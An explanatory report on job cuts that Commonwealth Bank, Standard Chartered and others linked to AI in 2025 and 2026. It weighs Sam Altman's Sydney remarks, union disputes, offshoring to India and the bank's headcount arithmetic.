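# AI and job cuts at Commonwealth Bank, Standard Chartered, HSBC and Amazon in 2025 and 2026

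## Altman's talk in Sydney and the four companies named beside it

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Standard Chartered, HSBC and Amazon all linked job losses to artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025 and 2026. Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest commercial bank. Standard Chartered and HSBC are British banks that do much of their business in Asia, and Amazon is an American online retailer and cloud-computing company. The technology involved is mostly generative AI, which writes text and code, answers questions and can speak on the telephone. It came into wide use after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Executives, economists and trade unions have argued ever since about how many office jobs it will remove, and how soon.

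Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (26 May 2026) covers a talk in Sydney by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was reassuring about jobs, but the article's sentence about Commonwealth Bank, Standard Chartered, HSBC and Amazon gave reason for concern.

### The interview

Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, interviewed Altman by video link at Accelerate AI, an event the bank held in Sydney. According to the bank's own write-up, *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" on technology and "pretty wrong" on the social and economic effects. For example, he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now", and said he was delighted to be wrong.

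Altman still did not dismiss the risk he had warned about. He said critics tell him he could have spared the world a lot of gloom, but he had seen a real risk that people ought to discuss. He added that "it still may", evidently meaning that it may yet come true. His widely reported remark was also narrower than most of the headlines about it. He said he did not expect "the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about, which does not rule out a good deal of disruption.

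His reason came from an experiment in which he let an AI answer his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, with a note saying that the reply came from "Sam's AI". He went back to writing some of the answers himself because the experiment had shown him how much people care about dealing with other people. He concluded that many jobs have a "human part" that AI cannot take over. Reuters pointed out that he cited no job figures.

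One executive's inbox is weak evidence for a claim about employment worldwide. The argument also applies only to jobs where people care who they are dealing with. That is little reassurance to staff who process payments or check documents and never meet a client, and these are the jobs Standard Chartered plans to reduce.

The bank's write-up contains another explanation, which Reuters left out. Altman called the models "incredibly smart" but said that economic adoption was "still very early". If companies have merely been slow to put the software to work, job losses may only be delayed, whereas many jobs are safe for good if customers and colleagues insist on human beings. Altman offered both explanations in the same talk of about half an hour, and he does not weigh one against the other in either account. He also said he would be "more concerned" if business leaders were still asking in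 a year's time whether AI had brought measurable productivity gains.

### What he had forecast before

Altman's earlier statements were less apocalyptic than the word "retraction" suggests. In June 2025, his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the hard parts of the coming years, but also predicted that the world would grow richer very quickly. A month later, he told a Federal Reserve conference of bankers and regulators that "entire classes of jobs will go away" and that entirely new ones would come. He opened that answer with "no one knows what happens next", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He added that people would still need medical care and that he would want to talk to a human, so he had already made the argument from human contact before Sydney.

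Altman took the opposite view of customer support. Cyber Daily's *Altman says AI won't create a job apocalypse* (2026) set the Sydney talk beside his remark at the same 2025 conference that some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone". He was speaking of support lines, where he said an AI now answers the phone, makes no mistakes and never transfers the caller. Commonwealth Bank tried to hand this work to a voice bot (software that answers customers' calls by speech) in 2025. Altman's May 2026 comments about his own messages don't explain why a bank's callers would mind dealing with an AI more or less than his colleagues do.

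Altman had also suggested that AI could make jobs change much faster than the normal rate, at which about half of all jobs change every 75 years. *AI not causing 'jobs apocalypse', says OpenAI CEO*, an article in HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, says that this has not happened on the timetable he expected.

*Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in Washington in March 2026, Altman predicted that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". He also complained that almost every company making layoffs blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". Blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons is called AI-washing.

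In Sydney, Altman gave up his guess about how fast junior office jobs would disappear, but not his view that AI will end some kinds of work. In October 2026 he was again saying that AI would upend jobs, though he thought young people who started businesses could profit from the upheaval (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*).

Altman did not name the companies that talk of an apocalypse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) treated the remark as part of a quarrel with Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and the timing supports that reading. In the same week Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in 2025, forecasting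 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within five years and that unemployment could reach 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an overview on a Chinese financial news site.

Altman was unfair to Olah and Amodei when he spoke of companies that "advocate" an apocalypse, because they had presented theirs as a danger. The two sides also disagreed less than their quarrel suggested. Wallstreetcn reports that by May 2026 Amodei was arguing that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% creates new demand for people, though he still warned that lasting unemployment was possible.

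### The sentence and its rewordings

Reuters wrote that a growing number of global companies, including HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank, "have announced some jobs within their companies were being replaced by AI". It gave no number or date for any of the four. Read literally, the quote means that AI was already doing work that employees used to do.

Other outlets soon changed the wording. Konduparty (2026), writing for the American Bazaar, described roles being "replaced or streamlined". *AI Won't Trigger Jobs Apocalypse After All* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS, described them as "replaced or reshaped by AI-driven tools and automation", and HRD also used "replaced or reshaped". PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction* credited Reuters but put the job losses in the future, referring to jobs that "would be replaced with AI". Cyber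 Daily made the strongest claim, that companies around the world, including Commonwealth Bank, had announced "major job cuts as a result of AI implementation".

These claims differ. A reshaped job still exists, perhaps with the same person in it. A job that "would be replaced" exists today and may still exist in five years. "As a result of AI implementation" is a claim about cause, and to support it a reporter would have to know why the company cut jobs as well as that it did. IANS and HRD gave no details of what any of the four companies had announced, so readers of either report could not tell whether "replaced" or "reshaped" was the right word.

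### Who had an interest

Reuters also reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, which could value it at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. OpenAI confirmed on 8 June that it had filed confidentially, which lets a company show its papers to the regulator before publishing them. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its valuation at the time at $852 billion. The offering has since been delayed. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and spoke of 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

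The reasons Wallstreetcn gives for AI executives softening their tone in 2026 include the wish to tell investors a good story, public hostility to AI, the absence of any collapse in the employment figures, and the technology's cost and uneven performance. The share sale is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could give executives a reason either to play down job losses or to emphasise them. Voters and regulators do not want to hear that AI will destroy jobs, but investors may be pleased to hear that it will save employers a great deal in wages.

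CommBank, which hosted Altman, had business ties to OpenAI. In August 2025 CommBank (2025) announced a multi-year partnership that made it OpenAI's "strategic banking partner in Australia", with engineers from both companies working on fraud detection and customer service. By December the bank was giving ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, to nearly 50,000 employees, according to OpenAI's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia builds AI fluency at scale* (2025). Comyn was therefore interviewing the head of one of his bank's suppliers. The bank is also one of the companies named in the Reuters sentence, but its account of the event reports Altman's relief about junior jobs and does not mention its own job cuts.

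Amazon has a far larger stake in OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $15 billion at once and the rest when certain conditions were met. OpenAI in turn expanded its contract for Amazon's cloud computing by $100 billion over eight years. About a week before the Sydney talk, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, also rejected predictions of mass unemployment from AI, PYMNTS noted.

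### What a company may mean

An employer that connects job cuts with AI may be making any of four claims, and each calls for different evidence.

A company may say that AI already does the work of the jobs it is cutting. This is the only one of the four claims that "being replaced by AI" describes exactly. Commonwealth Bank's voice bot is an example. The bank planned to dismiss 45 customer service employees but withdrew the plan after their union objected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *I Am Glad the Prediction Was Wrong*. Outsiders can test such a claim fairly soon by checking whether the software is in use and whether the work gets done without the employees.

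A company may also plan future cuts and count on AI to make them possible. Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, confirmed in May 2026 that the bank would cut its corporate functions, meaning support staff who do not deal with clients, by about 15% over four years (Fortune, 2026). The bank has set a definite figure, but the software is still unproven in most of those posts, and the bank can change the plan at any time before the deadline.

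A company may also cut jobs for other reasons while it spends heavily on AI. Axios reported Meta's dismissal of nearly 8,000 employees alongside the company's projected AI capital spending of at least $125 billion for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told the site that layoffs can offset the cost of AI, and that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. In such cases, AI may well have contributed to the cuts because the company needed money for it, even if it does not do the work of the people who left.

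The vaguest claim is that AI will remove some jobs, without giving a number or date. Jamie Dimon of the American bank JPMorgan Chase said the technology "will eliminate jobs", and in June Fortune (2026) quoted similar remarks from other bank chiefs. HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, said generative AI would eliminate some positions and create others, according to The Asia Business Daily. Such a statement doesn't commit the company to anything, and it would be true even if only one job were cut.

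Even a definite number can mislead, because companies count job cuts in different ways. An announced cut is the number or share of jobs a company says it will remove, whether or not it has done so. A realised cut is a fall in staff that has already happened, as shown by completed redundancies or by headcount, the number of people working for the company on a given date. Companies differ on whether headcount includes contractors. After announcing a cut, a company may use attrition (staff leaving of their own accord) and redeployment (moving someone whose job is ending into another job at the company). Standard Chartered's plan relies partly on redeployment, and Winters said that staff would get "every opportunity to reposition".

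An invented example shows how much the figures can differ. A bank with 10,000 employees announces that it will remove 1,000 posts. Over the next two years, 600 of the people in those posts resign or retire, and the bank does not replace them. It redeploys another 250 and makes the last 150 redundant. It also hires 300 engineers. The announced cut was 1,000, the redundancies came to 150, and headcount fell by 450 to 9,550. A newspaper could report any of the three numbers truthfully. None of them includes the people the bank would otherwise have hired to fill the 600 vacancies.

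## Commonwealth Bank: a voice bot, a reversal and further cuts

In late July 2025, Commonwealth Bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service posts because a voice bot had reduced calls. Companies that link job cuts to AI seldom name both the software and the posts, but here both were known, so the people doing the work could check the claim immediately. The bank withdrew the claim within a month and apologised. It has since announced several hundred more job cuts but linked very few of them to AI.

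### What the voice bot did

The bot took calls on the bank's general enquiries line. It worked out what each caller wanted and passed the call to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also identified and verified callers and handled balance checks, according to *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* in MPA, a magazine for mortgage brokers. A customer who only wanted a balance could presumably finish the call without speaking to anyone.

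The bot went live in June 2025, according to *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, a press release from the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank and insurance employees. The union said the round of cuts totalled 90 jobs. The 45 linked to the bot were in Direct Banking, which answers customers' calls. The others included people who replied to customers in the bank's online chat, and the union pointed out that the bank's Indian operation did the same work and was advertising for more staff.

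The bank said the voice bot saved 2,000 calls a week. MPA, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that this was the first time the bank had openly attributed job cuts to AI. The bank was vaguer in public, with a spokesperson telling iTnews that "some roles and work can change" because of its technology investments, and that staff could now concentrate on queries that need "empathy and experience". The bank offered to look for other jobs for the people affected, and said it had about 220 frontline vacancies in its retail division.

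Even at face value, a saving of 2,000 calls a week is small compared with 45 jobs. At ten minutes each, which is long for a balance check, the calls would have taken about 333 hours a week, or the work of roughly nine people at 38 hours each. Each call would have had to last about 50 minutes to fill 45 full-time jobs. The bot may also have shortened the calls that staff still answered, but the figure of 2,000 would not include that saving.

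Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that the bank had 2,400 contact centre staff, so the 45 posts were less than 2% of the total. If calls rose by 2% for some other reason, the bank would need about as many people as before.

### The union's objection and the reversal

The union said calls were rising. Its members called the bank's claim "an outright lie", according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, an update it published after the dispute. They reported that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In August the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's industrial tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

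The overtime is better evidence than the accusation of lying, because a bank that pays its call-centre staff to work longer hours is evidently short of them. But the union relied on what its members saw at work, not on call records, and both sides may have been right about the calls. The bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total kept rising for other reasons. In that case the software worked as intended, but the 45 jobs were not redundant because the bank still needed people to do them.

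Crozier (2025) reports in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank agreed to keep the roles on 21 August 2025, after a three-week review. The tribunal's next hearing was four days away. In a statement to Information Age, the bank said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It said it had apologised to the employees and should have been more thorough.

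According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The bank seems to have planned its staffing around a temporary rise.

The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave with the redundancy payment. The reversal saved all 45 posts, but some of the employees may well have left.

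During the dispute, the Finance Sector Union changed its explanation of the cuts. In July, its *‘A shameful act’: CBA replacing jobs with AI and offshoring to India* called the 45 posts the first example of jobs lost "as a direct result of AI". In August, its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of AI-washing, or "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs". The later accusation fits better with the overtime, since the bot had plainly not removed the need for staff. It also implies that the bank knew this when it announced the cuts. The bank did not say so in its admission, and a bad forecast would explain the facts equally well.

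### The other cuts of 2025 and the move to India

The posts linked to the voice bot were a small part of the year's cuts. In March the bank cut 164 technology jobs, most of them in Sydney, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank axes another 164 tech jobs despite commitment to “digital talent”*. A larger round followed in the middle of the year. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA workers to confront CEO Matt Comyn and board about AI* counts 283 redundancies in technology and retail banking in June, while Cyber Daily's *CBA cuts at least 45 jobs to make room for AI* gives 304 in July. The Nightly's *Bankwest to axe another 58 roles* reported a further 105 job cuts at Commonwealth Bank and 58 at Bankwest, its subsidiary in Western Australia. In October, the day before its annual general meeting, the bank announced another 108 cuts, which even the union did not attribute to AI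 or offshoring. The union and the press count and date these rounds differently, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

Offshoring was the union's main complaint about the mid-year round. Soon afterwards, the bank's Indian operation advertised more than 100 technology jobs, almost 70 of which had the same titles as jobs the bank had just cut in Australia. The union lodged a dispute over this too. It says the bank had to admit before the Fair Work Commission that it was moving roles to India, and then took down several of the advertisements. Almost 70 matching titles are hard to explain by chance, although people with the same title may do different work. The admission would confirm that the bank was moving at least some of the jobs, but only the union's account of it is public.

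The bank's Indian headcount grew from 5,630 to 6,788 in the financial year to mid-2025 and had risen 138% since 2022. Over the same three years its Australian workforce shrank by 3%, according to the Finance Sector Union. Cyber Daily put the Australian workforce at 38,000, so a 3% fall is about 1,200 jobs. India gained about 3,900 jobs, far more than Australia lost, which suggests that the bank was putting its growth there as well as moving existing work. A bank spokesman told The West Australian that it had hired almost 3,000 people since January, The Nightly reported.

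### The cuts of 2026

On 24 February the bank announced an A$90 million programme to prepare its staff for AI. It did not mention that it was also cutting 300 jobs that day. Capital Brief's *How CBA set the tone as corporate Australia faces AI jobs crossroads* noted that the union revealed the cuts in a press release. Most of the jobs were in technology, and the rest were in retail banking, institutional banking (services to large organisations) and human resources.

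The bank denied that AI was behind the cuts. A spokesperson said AI was changing how staff performed some tasks, "but it is not the driver of these role changes", according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *CBA Cuts 300 Jobs as It Prepares Workers for an AI-Driven Shift* (2026). The bank said it regularly reviewed the skills it needed, and indicated that it had consolidated technology roles. Chief executive Matt Comyn told the newspaper that AI's direct effect on the workforce was modest "at the moment" and that the bank had added employees over the previous calendar year. Total headcount can rise while Australian headcount falls, if the bank adds more jobs in India than it cuts in Australia.

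A day later the Australian software company WiseTech cut 2,000 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce, citing advances in AI. Commonwealth Bank had reason to be more careful, because six months earlier it had apologised for a cut it blamed on a voice bot. That history makes its denial weaker evidence than another company's would be. Angrisano objected because of the bank's profits rather than its explanation, calling the loss of 300 jobs "totally unacceptable" after a half-year profit of A$5.4 billion. She wanted the bank to use its new programme to find those people other work.

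The April cuts covered 119 jobs. Of these, 43 were at Bankwest, including mobile lending managers, who help customers through a home loan application. Other cuts were in home buying, product pricing and analytics, risk, and group strategy, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s latest cuts to frontline services*. A bank spokesperson told HR Leader that some roles were shrinking "as programs finish, work is simplified, and the mix of roles and skills" changes. In *Frontline services to be hollowed out as CBA ramps up job cuts*, the union replied that the bank was hollowing out its frontline services.

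Automation directly affected six of the 119 posts, according to *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026). The union also speaks of "half a dozen". No other round of cuts in 2026 came with such a figure. "Automation" is also a wider term than AI, since it covers ordinary software, such as programs that fill in forms or send reminders. Lending managers lost their jobs even though their work depends on personal contact, the part of a job that Altman said a month later AI could not take over.

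The July 2026 cuts covered 176 technology and engineering jobs, and the dispute was again about India. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported that the union accused the bank of "fake redundancies", saying it was advertising similar jobs there, and that the bank denied the work was going overseas. The union made a similar accusation in 2025 and says the bank had to concede the point, which makes the 2026 accusation more credible but does not prove it.

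The September cuts covered 172 jobs in the bank's technology team in New South Wales, and the bank expected to complete the redundancies by the end of November, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank planned to redeploy another 232 people from several divisions. It described the changes as "structural and operational" and said that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", which leaves open whether AI contributed to the cuts. Angrisano called the cuts "savage" and contrasted them with a record annual profit of A$11 billion.

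The union said the September round brought the year's total to more than 1,000 jobs. The four rounds add up to 767 jobs. Adding the 232 people due for redeployment in September gives 999, so the union probably counted staff who were due to move to other jobs at the bank. The bank said that more than 500 people whose roles it had cut in 2026 had "transitioned into other roles" there. If both figures are right, about half of those affected had found another job at the bank by late September. The bank's figure does not show whether the new jobs paid as well as the old ones.

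In a union survey of 1,700 Commonwealth Bank employees, 72% were worried about job security, 74% said their workload had grown in the past year, and half had considered leaving. At Bankwest, 85% were dissatisfied with their job security. The union says staff named offshoring and the spread of AI as the main reasons for their uncertainty. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than their colleagues, and the union was negotiating pay and conditions with the bank at the time. The survey measures how many people feared losing their jobs to AI, which may be far more than the number who lost them.

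### Splitting jobs into tasks

The bank is spending the A$90 million over three years on what it calls the Future Workforce Program. According to *Jobs Bloodbath* (Raphael, 2026), an online portal will map every role at the bank and show employees which other jobs would suit their skills, what skills they lack and what training they could take, including training in AI. Employees can also try out work in other parts of the bank. Comyn told The Sydney Morning Herald that the bank had been looking to replace "the traditional approach to workforce change", in which an employer talks to people once their job is already affected. He expected more demand for staff in financial crime, cybersecurity and specialist engineering.

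The method starts by splitting each role into tasks and listing the skills that go with them. The business adviser Mark Neely praised it in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (2026), reasoning that AI automates tasks and that almost no job consists of only one. Call-centre staff, for example, check callers' identities, give balances and sort out complicated complaints. The bot could do the first two tasks. In July 2025 the bank concluded from this that it had 45 people too many, but it should first have asked how much work remained and who would do it.

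However, dividing jobs into tasks does not necessarily save them. If ten people do the same job and software takes over a tenth of each person's tasks, the employer can share the remaining work among nine people and dismiss the tenth. A detailed list of tasks makes it easier to calculate such cuts. Neely may be right that almost no job disappears whole, but employees can still be dismissed when software takes over only part of their work.

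Employees also see less information than the bank does. The platform, which more than 34,000 of them had used by November 2026, relies on industry and technology trends and does not predict what will happen to individual roles. Neely said the bank has a more precise version for its own planning. Someone looking up a role on the platform might learn that AI is changing such jobs in general, but not that the bank plans to cut a particular team. Comyn said it was "perfectly understandable" that staff were nervous.

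The fund is modest for a bank of this size, at A$30 million a year, or about A$600 for each of its roughly 49,000 employees. By comparison, the bank spends A$2.4 billion a year on technology and capability, according to Commonwealth Bank's *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (2026). The May statement also draws a "crucial distinction between building a stronger organisation and simply making it smaller". The more than 500 people who changed jobs are the best evidence that the bank acts on this distinction. But the bank was already redeploying staff before the programme existed, so the programme may not account for all of those moves.

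The Finance Sector Union would rather have enforceable guarantees than a training programme, which the bank can change or end as it likes. It says it has asked for guaranteed retraining, a stronger redundancy process and protections covering AI and workers' data in talks on a new enterprise agreement, the collective contract between the bank and its staff. The existing agreement already obliges managers to consult employees about major changes and to consider their alternatives, and the union can take a breach of it to the tribunal.

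The union also doubts that training reaches the people who need it. In November 2026 it published *No Longer a Hypothetical*, a report on interviews with employees in banking, insurance and pension funds. CPA's *Finance workers* (2026), the union's summary in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, says that most saw benefits in AI but complained of rushed introductions, little or no training, and extra work correcting false information the software had given customers. One worker said the instruction was to "go ahead and figure it out". The interviews suggest how a tool meant to relieve staff could add to their workload, but they covered the whole industry and cannot show how common these problems are at Commonwealth Bank.

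### The parliamentary hearing

A committee of the Australian parliament questions the country's four largest banks at least once a year. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of Reference* for the inquiry include the banks' use of AI, particularly in loan processing, cyber security, fraud protection and customer service. The 2026 hearings were in Canberra on 12 and 13 November. The four banks had dismissed or planned to dismiss about 6,000 people since September 2025, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). ANZ alone had cut 3,500 employees in a year and denied that AI was the reason. Before the hearings, the committee's chair, Labor politician Ed Husic, said the banks were "cutting Australian jobs and getting that work done offshore", and called the way big business used AI "really serious".

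The most recent large cut was at National Australia Bank (NAB), which announced on 20 October that it would remove up to 2,500 jobs, about 6% of its workforce, by mid-2027, including up to 1,500 before the end of 2026. It later postponed the first dismissals until late January. NAB attributed the cuts to "rapid technological change", a harder economy, competition and customers' rising expectations, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026). Its announcement did not mention AI, and the union says NAB executives refused to confirm whether AI was the cause. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Pete Steel, NAB's head of technology and AI, had told another parliamentary committee that the bank had not lost any full-time equivalent employees to AI. He added that this would "only go so far".

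The way NAB carried out the cuts worsened its relations with the Finance Sector Union. An automated email to more than 400 employees revealed whose applications for voluntary redundancy the bank had accepted, before managers had spoken to those applicants. NAB said someone had entered a date by mistake. The union blamed the bank's hurry to cut 2,500 staff.

The committee heard on 13 November that 15 of NAB's 2,500 planned redundancies, or 0.6%, were related to AI, according to The Queenslander's *Big bank ‘deeply sorry’ for underpaying workers $127m* (2026). NAB had told the union that about 180 of the jobs would move to Vietnam and India. Together, AI and offshoring account for less than 8% of the planned cuts. NAB says it is making most of the other cuts because it wants fewer managers and less duplication, and its chief executive, Andrew Irvine, told the committee that the executive leadership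 group would shrink by 15%. The figure of 15 depends on what NAB counts as related to AI. If the bank cuts a manager's job because software has made reporting simpler, it could attribute the cut either to AI or to its plan to have fewer managers.

Irvine also defended having one in five of NAB's 43,000 workers in India and Vietnam, saying this was partly because Australia did not train enough people with the right skills. He said AI would "ultimately have implications" for the workforce in banking and every other industry.

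Comyn was due before the committee on the same day. The Queenslander reported Irvine's answers at length but none of Comyn's. In a report on its use of AI, released after the voice bot reversal, his bank accepted that the technology would end some jobs. According to HRD's *CBA*, the bank wrote, without giving a number, that some roles "will change or will no longer be required" over time and that new ones would emerge.

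In May 2026, Reuters wrote that Commonwealth Bank had announced AI was replacing some of its jobs. That correctly described the bank's July 2025 announcement, but the bank had decided nine months before the Reuters report to keep the 45 posts. Of the later cuts, the description clearly fits only the six posts from April 2026, and only if the automation involved was AI. Those six make up less than 1% of the 767 jobs in the year's four rounds.

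AI's effect on the bank's staffing is probably greater than six posts, but moving work to India probably explains more of its Australian job losses in 2025 and 2026 than AI does. Three of the four rounds of cuts in 2026 fell mainly on technology staff. AI tools can now do a good deal of a programmer's work, and the bank gave simpler work and changing technology among its reasons. But the bank has also been building up its technology work in India. The evidence that it moved Australian work there includes matching job titles, an Indian headcount that more than doubled in three years and, according to the union, an admission before the tribunal. The bank disputes that the July 2026 cuts moved work to India.

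## Standard Chartered's plan to cut support staff by 2030

On 19 May 2026, Standard Chartered told investors in Hong Kong that it would cut headcount in its corporate functions by more than 15% by 2030. The target covers several thousand posts across 54 markets, and the bank did not say which posts would go. Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, had linked 45 posts to software that was already answering calls.

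### What the bank counts

Standard Chartered's *Financial roadmap to 2028 and beyond* (2026), the finance chief's slides for the event, defines support staff in a footnote as year-end "non-frontline support services headcount" plus "non-outsourced non-employed workers". The latter are evidently contractors who work for the bank directly rather than for an outside supplier. In a transcript published by Standard Chartered (2026), Tanuj Kapilashrami, the chief operating officer, described the group as "technology, operations, all of our support areas". It therefore includes programmers and people who process payments, as well as staff in head-office departments such as human resources.

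The target is a net reduction in headcount. If the bank removes 100 support posts and creates 40 new ones, it is only 60 posts closer to its goal. The press release uses the word "roles", which could be read more loosely, but the slide specifies headcount.

Because contractors count, the bank can meet part of the target by letting their contracts run out, without making any employee redundant. Outsourced workers do not count, so handing a team's work to a supplier would also lower the figure, although people would still do the work. Kapilashrami told investors that the bank wanted fewer outside suppliers, which makes large-scale outsourcing less likely.

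### Why the press reported 7,000, 7,800 and 8,000

The bank's press release and slides gave the cut only as a percentage, more than 15% of support roles, and reporters worked out the number of jobs. Li (2026), in *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030*, started from the roughly 51,000 support staff the bank had in June 2025. Fifteen per cent of that is 7,650, which was reported as "more than 7,000". GMT8 Press' *Standard Chartered to Cut Over 15% of Corporate Roles* gives about 52,000 support staff, and 15% of that is 7,800. The Miami Herald paired 7,800 with the lower figure of 51,000, which makes the cut 15.3%. By August the usual number was "close to 8,000". These are all estimates of the same cut, and since the bank said "more than" 15%, the final number could be higher than any of them.

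The totals for the whole bank are harder to reconcile. Li gave 80,000 staff in May and Kapilashrami just over 81,000 in August, but in November the chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of about 100,000. The bank is unlikely to have hired 19,000 people in three months, and the most likely explanation is that Winters included contractors. When the bank calculates income per employee, it counts its direct contractors and the staff of SC Ventures, its innovation arm, as employees. Winters may have rounded a count of that kind.

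If so, press estimates of the cut may be too low, because reporters may have left contractors out of the base. Every 1,000 contractors in support work would add 150 jobs to a 15% cut. In the extreme case, if all 19,000 of the extra people work in support, the base would be about 70,000 and the cut about 10,500.

### The profit targets

The event was mainly about profit. The bank's main measure is return on tangible equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. It was 11.9% in 2025, and the bank wants more than 15% in 2028 and about 18% in 2030. The bank expects income to grow by 5 to 7% a year from 2025 to 2028 and earnings per share by a percentage in the high teens. It also promised to pay out at least 30% of profits as dividends, and assumed that bad loans would cost it 0.30 to 0.35% of its lending in a typical year. It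 plans to keep its core capital between 13 and 14% of its risk-weighted assets.

Standard Chartered plans to reduce its costs from 63% of income in 2025 to about 57% in 2028. It could do this while spending more, provided its income grows fast enough. Its adjusted figures for 2025 show income of about $20.8 billion and expenses of about $13.2 billion. If income grows by 5% a year, it will reach $24.1 billion in 2028, and the bank could spend $13.7 billion. At 7% growth, it could spend $14.5 billion. At these growth rates, expenses could rise by 4% to 10% over the three years. Pay rises alone could use up that increase, which gives the bank a reason to limit staff numbers.

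Li wrote that the bank expected to reach its profit goal through "deep headcount cuts" and an expansion of its wealth business. In the slides, the bank puts more weight on its choice of customers. It expects serving more affluent individuals and more financial institutions to add about 3.8 percentage points to the return by 2028. That is more than the whole planned increase, because the bank also expects loan losses to return to normal, which would offset part of the gain.

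Staff numbers enter the plan through another target, a rise of about 20% in income per employee by 2028. The number of staff this allows depends on how fast income grows. Dividing income growth over three years by 1.2 gives the workforce in 2028 as a share of the workforce in 2025:

| Income growth per year | Income in 2028 (2025 = 100) | Staff in 2028 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 115.8 | 96.5 |
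| 6% | 119.1 | 99.3 |
| 7% | 122.5 | 102.1 |

Total staff would thus have to be 3.5% lower at the slow end of the range and could be 2% higher at the fast end. For a bank of 81,000 people, that is between about 2,900 fewer and 1,700 more. Standard Chartered could meet the target with as many people as it has now if it hires client-facing staff as fast as it cuts support staff. If it spread the 7,650 cuts evenly over the five years from the end of 2025, about 4,600 support posts would be gone by the end of 2028. To keep its total headcount level, the bank would need to add 4,600 people to a client-facing workforce of about 29,000, an increase of 16%.

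A spokesperson told WealthBriefingAsia (2026) that the cuts were "explicitly focused on corporate functions" and that growth would "further offset likely reductions". The spokesperson inferred this from the expected rise in revenue per employee, but the more income each employee brings in, the fewer new people the bank needs to grow. Kapilashrami made a similar point to investors when she described "decoupling volume growth in our businesses from headcount growth". The bank may well hire more advisers for wealthy clients, but few of those jobs will suit someone who has spent ten years checking payments.

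### Inefficiency or AI

Executives explained the cut differently on different occasions. In its press release, Standard Chartered listed the cut under "disciplined workforce planning" and said in a separate point that it was expanding its use of automation, advanced analytics and AI to streamline its processes. Both points appear under a heading about a simpler and faster way of operating, so a reader could easily connect them, but the bank did not say that one would cause the other.

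Manus Costello, who had become interim finance chief the day before, based his case on the bank's "structural inefficiencies" and said its operations and support functions are somewhat less efficient than those of its peers (transcript, Standard Chartered, 2026). His slides included a comparison by the consultancy Aon, using 2024 data, in which the bank's operations and functions were 18% above the benchmark relative to revenue. In the talk, he mentioned AI only in a joke about an AI agent that shares his first name.

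That number is close to the size of the planned cut. A bank that spends 118 where its peers spend 100 must remove 18 of the 118, or 15.3%, to match them. Standard Chartered did not say it set its target this way, and the match may be a coincidence. The comparison is relative to revenue, so higher income would narrow the gap even without job cuts. Still, a bank with costs this far above its rivals' could have set a target of about 15% without any new technology.

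Winters gave AI a much larger role. In his main talk, which Standard Chartered (2026) also published, he said of the productivity plans, "All of this is going to be enabled by AI". He admitted that people talk "a lot of BS" about AI and that investors would probably hear some from his own bank, but insisted that the bank's uses of it were real. Li reported that Winters told a press conference that automation and AI would drive the reduction. Winters also spoke there of replacing "lower-value human capital", a remark that led him to write to staff the next day, according to Reuters' *StanChart CEO seeks to reassure staff over 'lower value human capital' comment* (2026).

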